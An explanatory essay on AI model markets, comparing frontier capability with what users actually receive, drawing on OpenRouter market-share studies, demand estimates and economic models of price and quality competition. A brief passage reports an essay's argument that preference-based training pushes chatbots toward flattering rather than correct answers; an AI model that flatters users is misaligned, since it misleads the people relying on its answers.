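# Whether Market Competition Raises AI Capability or Lets It Fall

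## What it would mean for AI capability to fall

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. The models have improved quickly, and many people credit competition, since a firm whose model falls behind can expect to lose customers. But the firms also compete on cost, and a weaker model is usually cheaper to run. It is therefore an open question whether competition always raises capability or can also lead firms to sell weaker models on purpose, weaken models already on sale, or stop developing stronger ones.

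Capability here means how well a model performs across tasks when it runs at full strength. In capability competition, firms try to win buyers with a model that can do what rival models can't. A firm that falls behind has to train a better model, which takes a lot of money and usually some months. In price competition, firms try to win buyers by charging less. They can do this by running an equally good model more cheaply, or by selling a worse one to buyers who won't notice or mind.

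### How companies sell models

Most people use these models through an app with a free tier and several paid ones. OpenAI's app, ChatGPT, had a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). A month earlier, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported OpenAI's count of more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, which means only about one in eighteen paid.

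A subscriber gets higher usage limits and often a different model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October, free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, chat with GPT-6 Luna. Subscribers to Plus, the next plan up, chat with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three, answers in chat only when someone on a plan more expensive than Plus picks the "Pro" setting. People who say they use ChatGPT may therefore be using different models.

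Programmers and businesses more often pay by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, which is roughly a word. They connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). In *Mass Intelligence*, a 2025 post on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School wrote that GPT-4 cost about $50 per million tokens when it came out, while GPT-5 nano, a more capable model, cost about 14 cents. Some developers also offer open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that any company with the hardware can run the model and sell access to it.

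A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights that a firm releases and sells under a name and price. Answering questions doesn't change the weights, so a version doesn't wear out with use. Someone who runs the same version with the same settings in five years will get answers of the same quality, except that the model won't know about anything that happened after its training.

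Newer models can push a released model down the rankings without anything about it changing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models when it came out in November 2025. About a year later, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed it as tied for 65th of 248. A seller can also decide to retire a model that hasn't changed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, developers could still call them through the API, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* pointed out. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, because other people hold copies.

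If AI gets worse for someone, the cause is nearly always the seller's choice of which version to sell, whom to sell it to, and how to run it.

### Four measures

People who disagree about whether AI is getting worse are often measuring different things. Four of them matter here:

- The frontier is the highest capability of any model that exists, including models that only their developers can use.
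- The public frontier is the highest capability that outsiders can buy.
- The typical user's model is the version that an ordinary user gets, which one can put as a single number by averaging capability over all users.
- Delivered quality is how good the answers are that a user of one named product actually receives, month by month, after the seller has settled everything that happens between the question and the reply.

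A regression is a fall over time in capability or in delivered quality, and the word means little until one adds which measure fell.

Researchers usually summarise capability with an index. The research group Epoch AI's index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale that gives models more credit for doing well on harder tests. The LessWrong post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch uses a model's highest score on each benchmark and publishes one figure for the model. The index therefore describes models at their best, which makes it suitable for comparing frontiers but a poor guide to what a user of a free app will get.

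The frontier and the public frontier used to be close together. In June 2024 Mollick said on a Stanford Seed podcast (2024) that a bank like Goldman Sachs had no secret model better than the one a child in Mozambique could use. That had changed by July 2026, when Anthropic was selling a model called Fable to the public but restricting a more powerful related model, Mythos, to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Axios. *Model access for third parties*, another LessWrong post, says that as of late June the public could not buy the strongest internal models at any price.

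Delivered quality is harder to follow, because one product name can cover several versions. From August 2026 OpenAI ran two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol at once, one tuned for chat and another in its work and coding products. A year earlier, "GPT-5" referred to both a family of models and the router, the software that sent each request to one of them. Mollick complained, in a comment Willison reposted on his blog, that a user who asked GPT-5 something might get the best AI available or one of the worst, and that this could change mid-conversation.

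The same version of a model can give different answers depending on its reasoning effort, which is how much computation it uses before replying. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels, from low to max, and that the default is high. A seller that lowered such a default would reduce the quality customers receive without changing the model's weights. Usage limits can also reduce quality. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

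Some requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index. Evaluators therefore had to choose what to measure. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some scored Fable 5 alone, and others included the refusals and fallbacks. The first group measured capability, and the second measured something much closer to delivered quality.

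The measures can diverge widely, as in this invented example. Suppose one firm makes every model in the world and has 100 users. In January its best model scores 100 on some index. Forty users pay for that model and get it at full strength, and the other sixty use a free model that scores 70. During the year the firm trains a model that scores 120 and keeps it for its own staff. The old flagship is expensive to run, so the firm withdraws it and gives paying users a cheaper model that scores 96, under the same product name. It also improves the free model to 74, and half of the paying users find that good enough and stop paying. Finally, the firm lowers the default effort in the paid plan, which reduces the quality of answers to that of a model scoring 92, and routes one in ten paid requests to the free model.

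| Measure | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 100 | 120 |
| Public frontier | 100 | 96 |
| Typical user's model (average) | 82 | 78 |
| Delivered quality of the paid plan | 100 | 90 |

The average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 for January and 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 74 = 78.4 for December. Delivered quality in December is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 74 = 90.2. Index points don't average this neatly, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on that. The average fell even though the free model improved, partly because people moved from the better model to the worse one. The frontier improved greatly over the same year, so anyone who tracked only the frontier would have missed the decline.

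### Why a record of the best so far cannot fall

Charts of AI progress usually plot the record, which is the highest capability any model has reached so far. If c₁, c₂, …, cₜ are the capabilities of all the models up to some date, in order of release, the record is Rₜ = max(c₁, …, cₜ). After the next release it is max(Rₜ, cₜ₊₁), which can't be lower than Rₜ. If every firm spent the next five years releasing only models worse than the current best, the line would stay flat.

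The reasoning models on Epoch AI's chart of the frontier are the ones that held the top score when they came out: o1-mini at about 137 in September 2024, o1 at 143 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145 in March 2025, and o3 at 147 in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini. That is good evidence that the best models keep improving. But a single model from one firm is enough to set a new record, so the top score can rise even if other models get worse.

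Even the public frontier can drop without such a chart showing it. Axios reported that in June 2026, Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under US export controls. Anthropic's customers could buy less capability during those weeks than before, but Fable's score still counted toward the record. Detecting a fall would require plotting the best model on sale at each date, the average across users, or the same product's results on the same test every month.

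### Who thinks AI can get worse

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is Mollick's rule, "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." It is the last of his four rules for working with AI, which he set out in his book *Co-Intelligence* and on the Stanford podcast, where he also criticised startups for building around the problems of present-day models. The rule is planning advice about what will be on sale later, so it is mainly a claim about the public frontier. He also thought AI was unlikely to stay where it was, and told Knowledge at Wharton that he expected either linear or exponential growth. He doesn't seem to think that every answer from every product will improve, given what he wrote about GPT-5. *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, his June 2026 piece in One Useful Thing, still describes models that "get ever better" and that are sometimes "hilariously worse"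 than the person using them.

Others have turned the rule into a general prediction. Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of media and public policy at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, attacked that prediction in *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse*, a September 2025 essay for Prospect. He objects that people treat AI as a purely technical system, when its users and owners also shape it, as they shaped web search. Companies train chatbots partly on which answers users prefer, and users prefer flattery, so the training can favour agreeable answers over correct ones. Owners can also make a model worse deliberately. When Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, named misinformation as the biggest threat to western civilisation, Musk objected, and by the next day it was naming low fertility instead.

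The essay also repeats cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's suggestion that progress from scale alone might be levelling off. That suggestion has held up poorly, since the top score on Epoch's index rose by about twenty points in roughly the following year. The arguments about flattery and Grok concern the quality users receive, so a higher top score doesn't rebut them.

Rufus Rock, a researcher who has studied how Amazon steers its shoppers' attention, made a more economic version of the reply that November. In *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?* he accepts that the technology may keep improving but argues that the user's experience need not improve with it. He describes looking for a candle that smelled somewhere between a pine forest and an old bookshop. ChatGPT found him five good candidates, and he thinks the same search would have been hopeless on Amazon. He argues that it worked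 so well because nobody had yet distorted the results to make money. AI companies were losing money that their investors wanted back, and he expected the companies to recover it as earlier platforms had, with more advertising and less relevant results.

Rock was right about the advertising, at least. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* now says that ads may appear in certain countries. But his argument requires the answers to get worse, and placing an ad beside an answer doesn't by itself make the answer worse.

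A third view is that the top keeps rising while most people get something weaker. Axios described a hierarchy that runs from free users through paid, power and preview users to insiders, who test what no one else can use. The clearest example is access to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost no free ChatGPT users had regular access to one before GPT-5. Within days of its launch, 7 percent of them had used the most powerful models through its router, according to OpenAI figures in *Mass Intelligence*. By August 2026, free users had lost that access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

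OpenAI objected to the article's original framing, pointing out that its new free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better than the previous free default and, in OpenAI's own tests, gave answers containing a factual error about 62 percent less often. The Decoder accepted this but kept its main point, that the gap between free and paid tiers was large and many users didn't know about it. Both claims can be true because OpenAI compared Luna with the old free model, while The Decoder compared it with what subscribers get. Neither comparison shows a regression. A test for regression would compare Luna, thinking for as long as it is allowed, with the GPT-5 reasoning model that some free users had access to a year earlier.

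Buyers also sometimes choose weaker models themselves, even when sellers offer better ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many firms' models, the investor Tunguz found that about 82 to 85 percent of the use of the most popular models went to ones scoring more than a tenth below that week's best. His data run from November 2025 to May 2026, and the share going to models near the top shrank slightly over that time.

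OpenAI expected many of its subscribers to do the same. At the start of 2026 it forecast that Go, at $8 a month, would grow to 112 million users within the year, and that Plus, at $20, would shrink by 80 percent to 9 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go*. A subscriber who switched from Plus to Go in late October went from chatting with GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna, though neither model had got worse.

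## How buyers reward more capable models

Many buyers settle for weaker models, yet AI companies keep spending heavily on stronger ones. The usual explanation is that when a rival releases a better model, some customers switch to it, and a firm that hasn't improved its own model earns less than it otherwise would have. The strength of this incentive depends on how many customers switch, how fast they switch, and whether they leave for a better model or just a cheaper one.

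Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the process week by week on the OpenRouter marketplace, where customers can change models by editing one line of code and pay the developer's posted price plus a small fee. They reconstructed sales for 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, using archived copies of the site's public rankings and, for recent months, its official data feed. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price, and expressed it as a share of the week's revenue from all paid versions.

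They also needed a single scale of capability for the whole period. Artificial Analysis publishes an index but has rescaled it several times, so they built their own from the individual benchmark results. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores zero on this scale, and one unit is one standard deviation, which measures how widely the models on sale differ. The best model on sale improved by about 1.03 units a year, so a lead of one standard deviation is roughly a year of progress in the best model.

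### How fast a model loses its share

Zhang and colleagues call a version a frontier version if it ranked in the top tenth of models on sale in the week it arrived. Sixty-two versions qualified. New models usually take a few weeks to catch on, so they measure the decline from week four. Twelve weeks after that, the median frontier version had lost half of its revenue share. After twenty weeks it had lost three quarters, and after a year about 96 percent, even though its weights had not changed.

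GPT-4o, a typical case, rose to 18 percent of paid revenue, then fell in steps as rivals released comparable models. A year after launch, its share was under 1 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell much faster. It held more than 80 percent in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers mostly switch off a version long after most of its buyers have left. When they announce a retirement, typically eleven months after release, the version has about a fortieth of its peak share.

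The 96 percent loss is a loss of share in a market that grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. In dollars, the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than it had at the start. OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers, and if we measure against their growth instead, the fall in dollars is between 67 and 78 percent. On OpenRouter itself, a firm that left its model unchanged mostly missed out on growth and did not necessarily lose existing sales.

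### Who gains what the old model loses

To work out where the share went, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a version's share depends on its appeal relative to everything else on offer. They treated appeal as constant for versions that were at least 26 weeks old and whose price hadn't changed that week. When those versions lose share, the alternatives must have improved, and the size of the loss measures by how much. They can then split any version's decline according to which products gained.

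Newer versions from rival firms accounted for 84 percent of the average frontier version's first-year decline, and newer versions from its own developer for 14 percent. Price changes on older models accounted for essentially nothing. If one allows for customers who prefer to stay with the same developer, the developer's own successors account for about a third and rivals for 79 percent. (The figures can add up to more than 100 because other parts of the calculation offset some of the decline.)

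The four-fifths figure is uncertain. Only 28 frontier versions stayed on sale long enough to enter the calculation, and the 95 percent interval for the rivals' part runs from 63 to 112 percent. Using year-old versions for comparison lowers the estimate to 53 percent. The timing of releases adds little evidence that rivals are responsible. An existing model's revenue share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, but it also fell by about 21 percent in the few four-week periods when none did. Existing models also lost no more to strong newcomers than to weak ones. The paper explains that the leading models it follows faced a comparable release more than once every two weeks, so the effects of separate releases overlap. That is plausible, but it means the case that rivals cause the losses depends on the accounting behind the four-fifths figure.

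Old models seem to lose share because apps switch to newer ones, not because the apps built on them are dying out. Among 277 apps whose model use OpenRouter publishes, older models lost share within the apps, and apps that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the others. In coding apps, a new frontier version typically became one of the ten most-used models in the same week it arrived on OpenRouter.

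In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked usage for twenty days before and after several big releases. Their results are harder to reconcile with rivals taking most of the share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usage of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week of its release in August 2025, while usage of the other leading models continued as before.

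Both sets of results can be right, because a newcomer that brings in new usage lowers everybody else's share even if no customer leaves. Zhang and colleagues would record this as share that a rival gained, so some of the four fifths is new usage that went to rivals. Losing growth still gives a firm a good reason to train a better model, though a less urgent one than losing existing customers.

The finding that price explains almost none of the decline covers only price changes on models that were already on sale. If a new model wins customers because it launches at a tenth of the usual price, the accounting records this as the effect of a newer rival, not of a lower price. Grok Code Fast 1 was such a case, since xAI subsidised it and one popular coding app offered it free. Determining whether buyers choose newer models for their capability or their price requires a separate estimate of how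 much they care about each.

### What a better model is worth in price

Zhang and colleagues estimated this with a standard model of choice, in which each customer picks the version that is worth most to them, given its capability, its price and a random element for how well it happens to suit them. If two versions differ only in capability and price, their shares of tokens stand in the ratio

s₁ / s₂ = exp[θ(k₁ − k₂)] × (p₂ / p₁)^λ

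Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, k₁ and k₂ the capabilities in standard deviations, and p₁ and p₂ the prices per token. θ measures how sensitive demand is to capability, and λ how sensitive it is to price. The main estimates are θ = 2.74 and λ = 0.69.

If two models cost the same and one is one standard deviation more capable, its share will be exp(2.74), or about fifteen, times as large. If they are equally capable but one costs half as much, the cheaper model's share will be 2^0.69, or about 1.6, times as large. A seller could get the same gain from a capability lead of ln(1.6)/2.74, or about 0.17, standard deviations, which is two months of progress at the frontier. A seller whose model is one standard deviation behind would have to charge about one fifty-third of the leader's price to have an equal share.

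The 0.69 estimate, which would make cutting prices a poor way to win customers, is probably too low. It comes from comparing expensive models with cheap ones, and expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. Buyers who pay for those advantages will seem not to mind the price. The paper tried to avoid this problem by using DeepSeek's release of very cheap models in January 2025 as a shock to relative prices, but the method gave about the same answer for every eight-week window in the data, so it wasn't picking up the shock.

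The estimate also fits badly with how firms behave. It implies a price elasticity of about −0.7 for the typical version, meaning that a 1 percent price increase reduces sales by 0.7 percent. A firm with such customers could earn more by raising its price, and it would keep doing so until customers became more price-sensitive. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated λ in other ways. They tracked closed models' sales after developers changed list prices, allowing for the weeks customers take to respond. They also calculated how price-sensitive customers would have to be to explain the observed profit margins or, separately, the observed premium for capability. The table repeats the worked example with those values, keeping θ at 2.74.

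| Basis for the price coefficient | λ | Halving the price multiplies share by | Same gain from capability (standard deviations) | Discount that offsets a one-unit capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions (main estimate) | 0.69 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 53 times cheaper |
| Developers' own price changes | 0.87 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 23 times cheaper |
| Margins, each version priced alone | 1.39 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 7 times cheaper |
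| Margins, developer's whole range | 1.87 | 3.7 | 0.47 | 4.3 times cheaper |
| Premium for capability (highest value) | 2.05 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 3.8 times cheaper |

At the top of the range, halving the price is worth about six months of frontier progress instead of two. The lower rows may slightly overstate how much price matters to buyers. Capable models tend to be expensive, so a higher estimate of buyers' sensitivity to price would probably come with a higher estimate of their sensitivity to capability. The margins used in two of the rows are also indirect, because nobody outside the closed developers knows their margins. They come from open-weight models, where one can compare the developer's price with that of the cheapest company hosting the same weights.

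Buyers still reward capability in every row. Even on the assumption least favourable to capability, a seller a year behind the frontier has to cut its price by nearly three quarters. But discounts that large aren't unusual in this market. Semafor reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. To match DeepSeek's share of tokens, Fable would need a capability lead of about one standard deviation on the main estimate and nearly three on the highest.

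Buyers also consider more than the price per token. Reasoning models got about a seventh of the share that other models of equal capability, price and speed would have got, which the paper attributes to the extra tokens they use on each task. Demand may also have become less sensitive to capability. When Zhang and colleagues split their data at May 2025, θ was 3.19 before and 2.56 after, so the reward for one standard deviation of capability fell from about 24-fold to about 13-fold. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that coding agents now dominate the traffic and concentrate on a few top models that differ little from one another.

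### What it costs to stand still

The same estimates give a formula for how fast an unchanged model should lose share:

dᵢ = θ × Σ sₘgₘ

Here dᵢ is the yearly rate at which version i loses share, in log points. One log point of decline leaves 37 percent of the original share, and two leave 14 percent. The sum covers all alternatives to version i, where sₘ is alternative m's share and gₘ is its yearly capability growth. The rate of loss is the capability sensitivity of demand times the average capability growth of the alternatives, weighted by share. If every alternative keeps pace with the frontier, which improves by g a year, the formula simplifies to dᵢ = θ(1 − sᵢ)g.

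The average frontier version had about 1.6 percent of the market in its first year, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points, which leaves about 6 percent. The accounting, which uses neither θ nor g, gives a loss of 2.56 log points, which is close for two methods that share so little.

The formula also applies to a company that stops releasing models. In early 2026 a leading developer on OpenRouter had about 27 percent of the market across all its versions. If it released nothing more while other developers carried on, its share would fall by 2.07 log points in a year, to about an eighth of what it was.

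If every closed developer stopped improving at the same time, the formula implies that each would lose 0.53 log points of market share a year, or about 41 percent. That share would go to what the paper calls the outside option, which in its theory is an open-weight alternative that keeps up with the frontier. But open-weight developers may well rely on closed ones to show what is possible, or slow down when they do. If nobody improves, the formula gives no loss, because buyers penalize a firm only for falling behind the others.

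Developers keep their customers better than individual models do. After a release put a developer ahead, its lead over the leading group shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Its extra revenue showed no measurable decline over that year, though the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic had the largest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks up to spring 2026, and it kept that position by releasing new models as its older ones fell out of use.

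### Where cheaper capability comes from

Zhang and colleagues also built several price indexes, which moved very differently. The first tracks the quality-adjusted price, or the price of a fixed level of capability. They estimated how list prices vary with a model's capability, speed, maximum input length, and whether it is a reasoning or an open-weight model, then measured how prices changed after adjusting for those differences. This index fell by 71 percent a year, so the price of a given level of capability halved in under seven months.

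The second index follows the same versions from one week to the next. With every version counted equally, it fell 14 percent a year. Weighted by use, it rose about 11 percent a year, mainly because Google and DeepSeek each ended a promotional price on a heavily used model. List prices changed in only 3.5 percent of version-weeks, though some changes were large, such as the 80 percent cut to the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that Fortune (2026) reported.

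Capability gets cheaper mainly because developers release new models that offer more of it per dollar. The price of an older model usually stays the same, and its buyers gradually switch to newer ones.

When prices fall, buyers can pay less for the same capability or pay the same for a better model. In 2025 they mostly chose the better model. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens sold on OpenRouter by the score of the model that handled them, and the median score rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December while the average price per token stayed roughly level. A shorter version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 and describes firms as upgrading to more capable models as prices fall (quoted at length in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). Even so, at the 90th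 percentile, the tokens sold in December 2025 came from models scoring about 0.6, when the best on sale scored over 0.7.

The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the marketplace's annual study. A third of the drop came from customers reusing stored input, for which sellers charge less, 28 percent from customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and 16 percent from a rise in the share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. Over the same months, customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens and spent 8.4 times as much.

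Much of that was a new kind of use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79 percent of November's tokens to agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, up from 19 percent a year earlier. An agent may reread its own work dozens of times, so a price difference that hardly matters to someone asking a question can matter a lot to someone running agents. The lower average therefore shows that much of the new demand went to cheap models, but it doesn't show that existing customers went back to worse ones.

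### Why so many buyers paid ten times more

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Yet buyers mostly chose closed models in 2025. Their paper's introduction gives the open-weight share as consistently below 30 percent of tokens, but data later in the paper show it rising from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and falling back to 25 percent by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) likewise found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens on average, though they cost about six times as much as open ones.

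Either the index misses something that buyers value, or buyers value open-weight models less for other reasons, such as worries about privacy, brand or customer support. In the first case, buyers would care even more about quality than estimated. In the second, a good part of the apparent reward for capability would be a reward for being a familiar American company.

Buyers can also be slow to take up a lower price when the model is the same. Many companies host the same open-weight models at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues used those differences to estimate how demand responds. A host that charged 1 percent less sold about 1.1 percent more tokens. That is a weak response for models with identical weights, and some of it may come from OpenRouter's routing, which takes price into account. Total demand for tokens must respond even less, since part of a host's gain comes from other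 hosts. The researchers take this as evidence that falling prices don't raise total spending in the short run, but they leave open whether lower prices could do so over several years, as firms find new uses.

Open-weight models did much better after that. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they handled 56 percent of all tokens in August 2026 on a second marketplace, run by the software company Vercel. Most of the recent figures for OpenRouter count Chinese models, which overlap heavily with open-weight ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter are based in China, and that those seven supplied 83 percent of all open-weight tokens there. Chinese models' share of the tokens that US companies bought on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to at least 30 percent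 in every week from February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent, according to Park (2026) in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that all customers used, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). The three most used models on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early December were all Chinese, and Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth.

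The demand estimates make this shift less surprising. With λ at 0.69, a 90 percent discount is worth about 0.58 standard deviations of capability. The best open-weight model trailed the frontier by 0.76 in early 2024, too much for the discount to offset. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.39, and the discount was more than enough. This is only a rough comparison, since the discount dates from 2025 and applies to models with equal scores. Still, it suggests that improvement in the cheap models could explain the shift without any change in how much buyers value quality.

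Cheap models also have a much larger share of tokens than of revenue. If open-weight models handled 56 percent of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would bring in only about 11 percent of the revenue. A company with a clearly better model can therefore still compete for most of the revenue, even when most tokens go elsewhere. According to Semafor, some customers now use a top model for complex tasks and cheap open-weight models for most of the rest, which can cut their bills by up to 95 percent.

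### How far beyond OpenRouter this holds

OpenRouter made up just under 1 percent of the market when Nagle and Yue measured it in 2025. Its customers are mostly app developers who chose it because they wanted to be able to switch. They don't include big companies with negotiated contracts or the hundreds of millions of people who use AI developers' own apps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their rates as those for buyers who are free to leave.

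Large companies probably switch models more slowly, because they have to test a new one on their own work before relying on it. Demirer and colleagues had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers include more established firms. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of Azure customers used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several still gave one model over 90 percent of their work. But when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, the share of customers using the two most popular older models dropped immediately. Those customers were taking the next model from the same supplier, so the drop is weak evidence of how readily they would leave for a rival.

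A model version can lose its traffic even faster in consumer apps than on OpenRouter, because the company usually changes the default model for everyone on release day. But the company makes that choice, and if the new model is worse, users can punish the company only by leaving the app or cancelling their subscription, which is a bigger step than editing a line of code.

The speed also depends heavily on what people use the model for. OpenRouter sorts its traffic into twelve uses, and the headline figures mainly describe one of them.

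| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 | 3.03 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 | 2.06 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 | 1.73 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 | 2.23 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 2.20 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 | 1.51 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 1.83 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 | 1.59 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | 0.54 |

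The decay formula predicts the right speed on average across all twelve uses, with no number adjusted to make it fit. For translation, however, it predicts that a frontier version will lose about 3 percent of its share a week, and the measured loss is zero. Translators seem to adopt models late and keep them. Versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens in 2026 but only 0.2 percent of programming tokens. Frontier versions also lose share in role-play more slowly than predicted, apparently for the same reason.

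Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 the models people used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation, and that translation customers paid about 17 cents per million input tokens. A translation model that was good enough last year is usually good enough now, so a firm that sold only to translators could leave its model unchanged for a year and lose very little. A firm that did the same while selling to programmers would have lost half its share in nine weeks.

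## How price competition differs from capability competition

A seller that is losing customers can train a better model or charge less. A better model sets the firm further apart from its rivals, at least for a while, whereas a lower price usually leads rivals to cut their prices too. When the models are nearly alike, these cuts can continue until no firm makes a profit. A firm that is behind can therefore lose money by catching up, because its model becomes more like its rivals' models.

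### Two sellers with the same model

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the extreme case of price competition in 1883. Suppose two companies sell identical models that each cost $1 per million tokens to run, and buyers always choose the cheaper one. If both charge $2, they split the market and each earns 50 cents for every million tokens sold in total. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it gets all the customers and earns 90 cents instead. The other then does best by charging slightly less, and the undercutting continues until both charge $1. Neither can then gain by changing its price, because it would lose every customer if it charged more and lose money on every sale if it charged less.

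If one company finds a way to run the model for 60 cents, it can charge just under $1, take the whole market and keep the difference. If both companies do, the price falls to 60 cents and buyers get the entire saving.

A price of $1 covers only the cost of running the model, not the cost of training it, so a company that spent a billion dollars building a model exactly as good as its rival's would never recover any of that money.

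Price competition is weaker in real markets than in Bertrand's model, where all buyers switch to the cheapest seller. Hosts of open-weight models come closest to his setting because they sell the same weights, yet Demirer and colleagues found that a host charging 1 percent less sold only about 1.1 percent more. Bertrand's argument also holds only if each seller has enough computing power to serve the whole market. A company short of chips can't take all of its rival's customers, however little it charges.

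### When one model is better

Sellers can escape this trap if their products differ. Products are vertically differentiated when all buyers agree which is better but differ in how much they would pay for it. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) gives the standard analysis, in which firms first decide whether to enter the market, then how good a product to make, and finally what to charge. This order, which suits AI companies well, puts prices last because a firm can change a price at will, while changing the product means changing how it is made.

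The buyers in that paper differ in income. The arithmetic is easier if they differ instead in their taste for quality. *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (Wauthy, 1996) works out this version in full. A buyer with taste θ gets a benefit of θs − p from a product of quality s at price p. The buyer picks whichever product gives the larger benefit, or buys nothing if both benefits are negative.

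Suppose two firms sell AI models of quality 10 and 5, tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and running the models costs nothing. A buyer with a taste of 0.9 would pay up to 9 for the better model and 4.5 for the weaker one. Write p_H for the price of the better model and p_L for the price of the weaker one. The better model's extra 5 units of quality are worth the extra money to anyone whose taste exceeds (p_H − p_L)/5. The weaker model is worth buying for anyone whose taste exceeds p_L/5. The shares of buyers are therefore

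share_H = 1 − (p_H − p_L)/5

share_L = (p_H − p_L)/5 − p_L/5

Each firm chooses the price that maximises price times share, taking the other's price as given. That gives p_H = (5 + p_L)/2 and p_L = p_H/4, and the only solution is p_H = 20/7, or about 2.86, and p_L = 5/7, or about 0.71. Four sevenths of potential buyers choose the better model, two sevenths choose the weaker one, and the remaining seventh buy nothing. Profits are about 1.63 for the better model's seller and 0.20 for the weaker model's. The better model is twice as good, but its seller earns eight times as much because it has twice as many customers and charges four times the price.

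For any two qualities H and L, with H the higher, the profits are

π_H = 4H²(H − L) / (4H − L)²

π_L = HL(H − L) / (4H − L)²

Both formulas have the gap H − L as a factor, so both profits fall to zero when the models are equally good, as in Bertrand's result. In the table, the leader stays at 10 while the follower improves.

| Follower's quality | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
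|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.21 | 0.42 | 2.22 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.71 | 1.63 | 0.20 |
| 5.71 | 2.50 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

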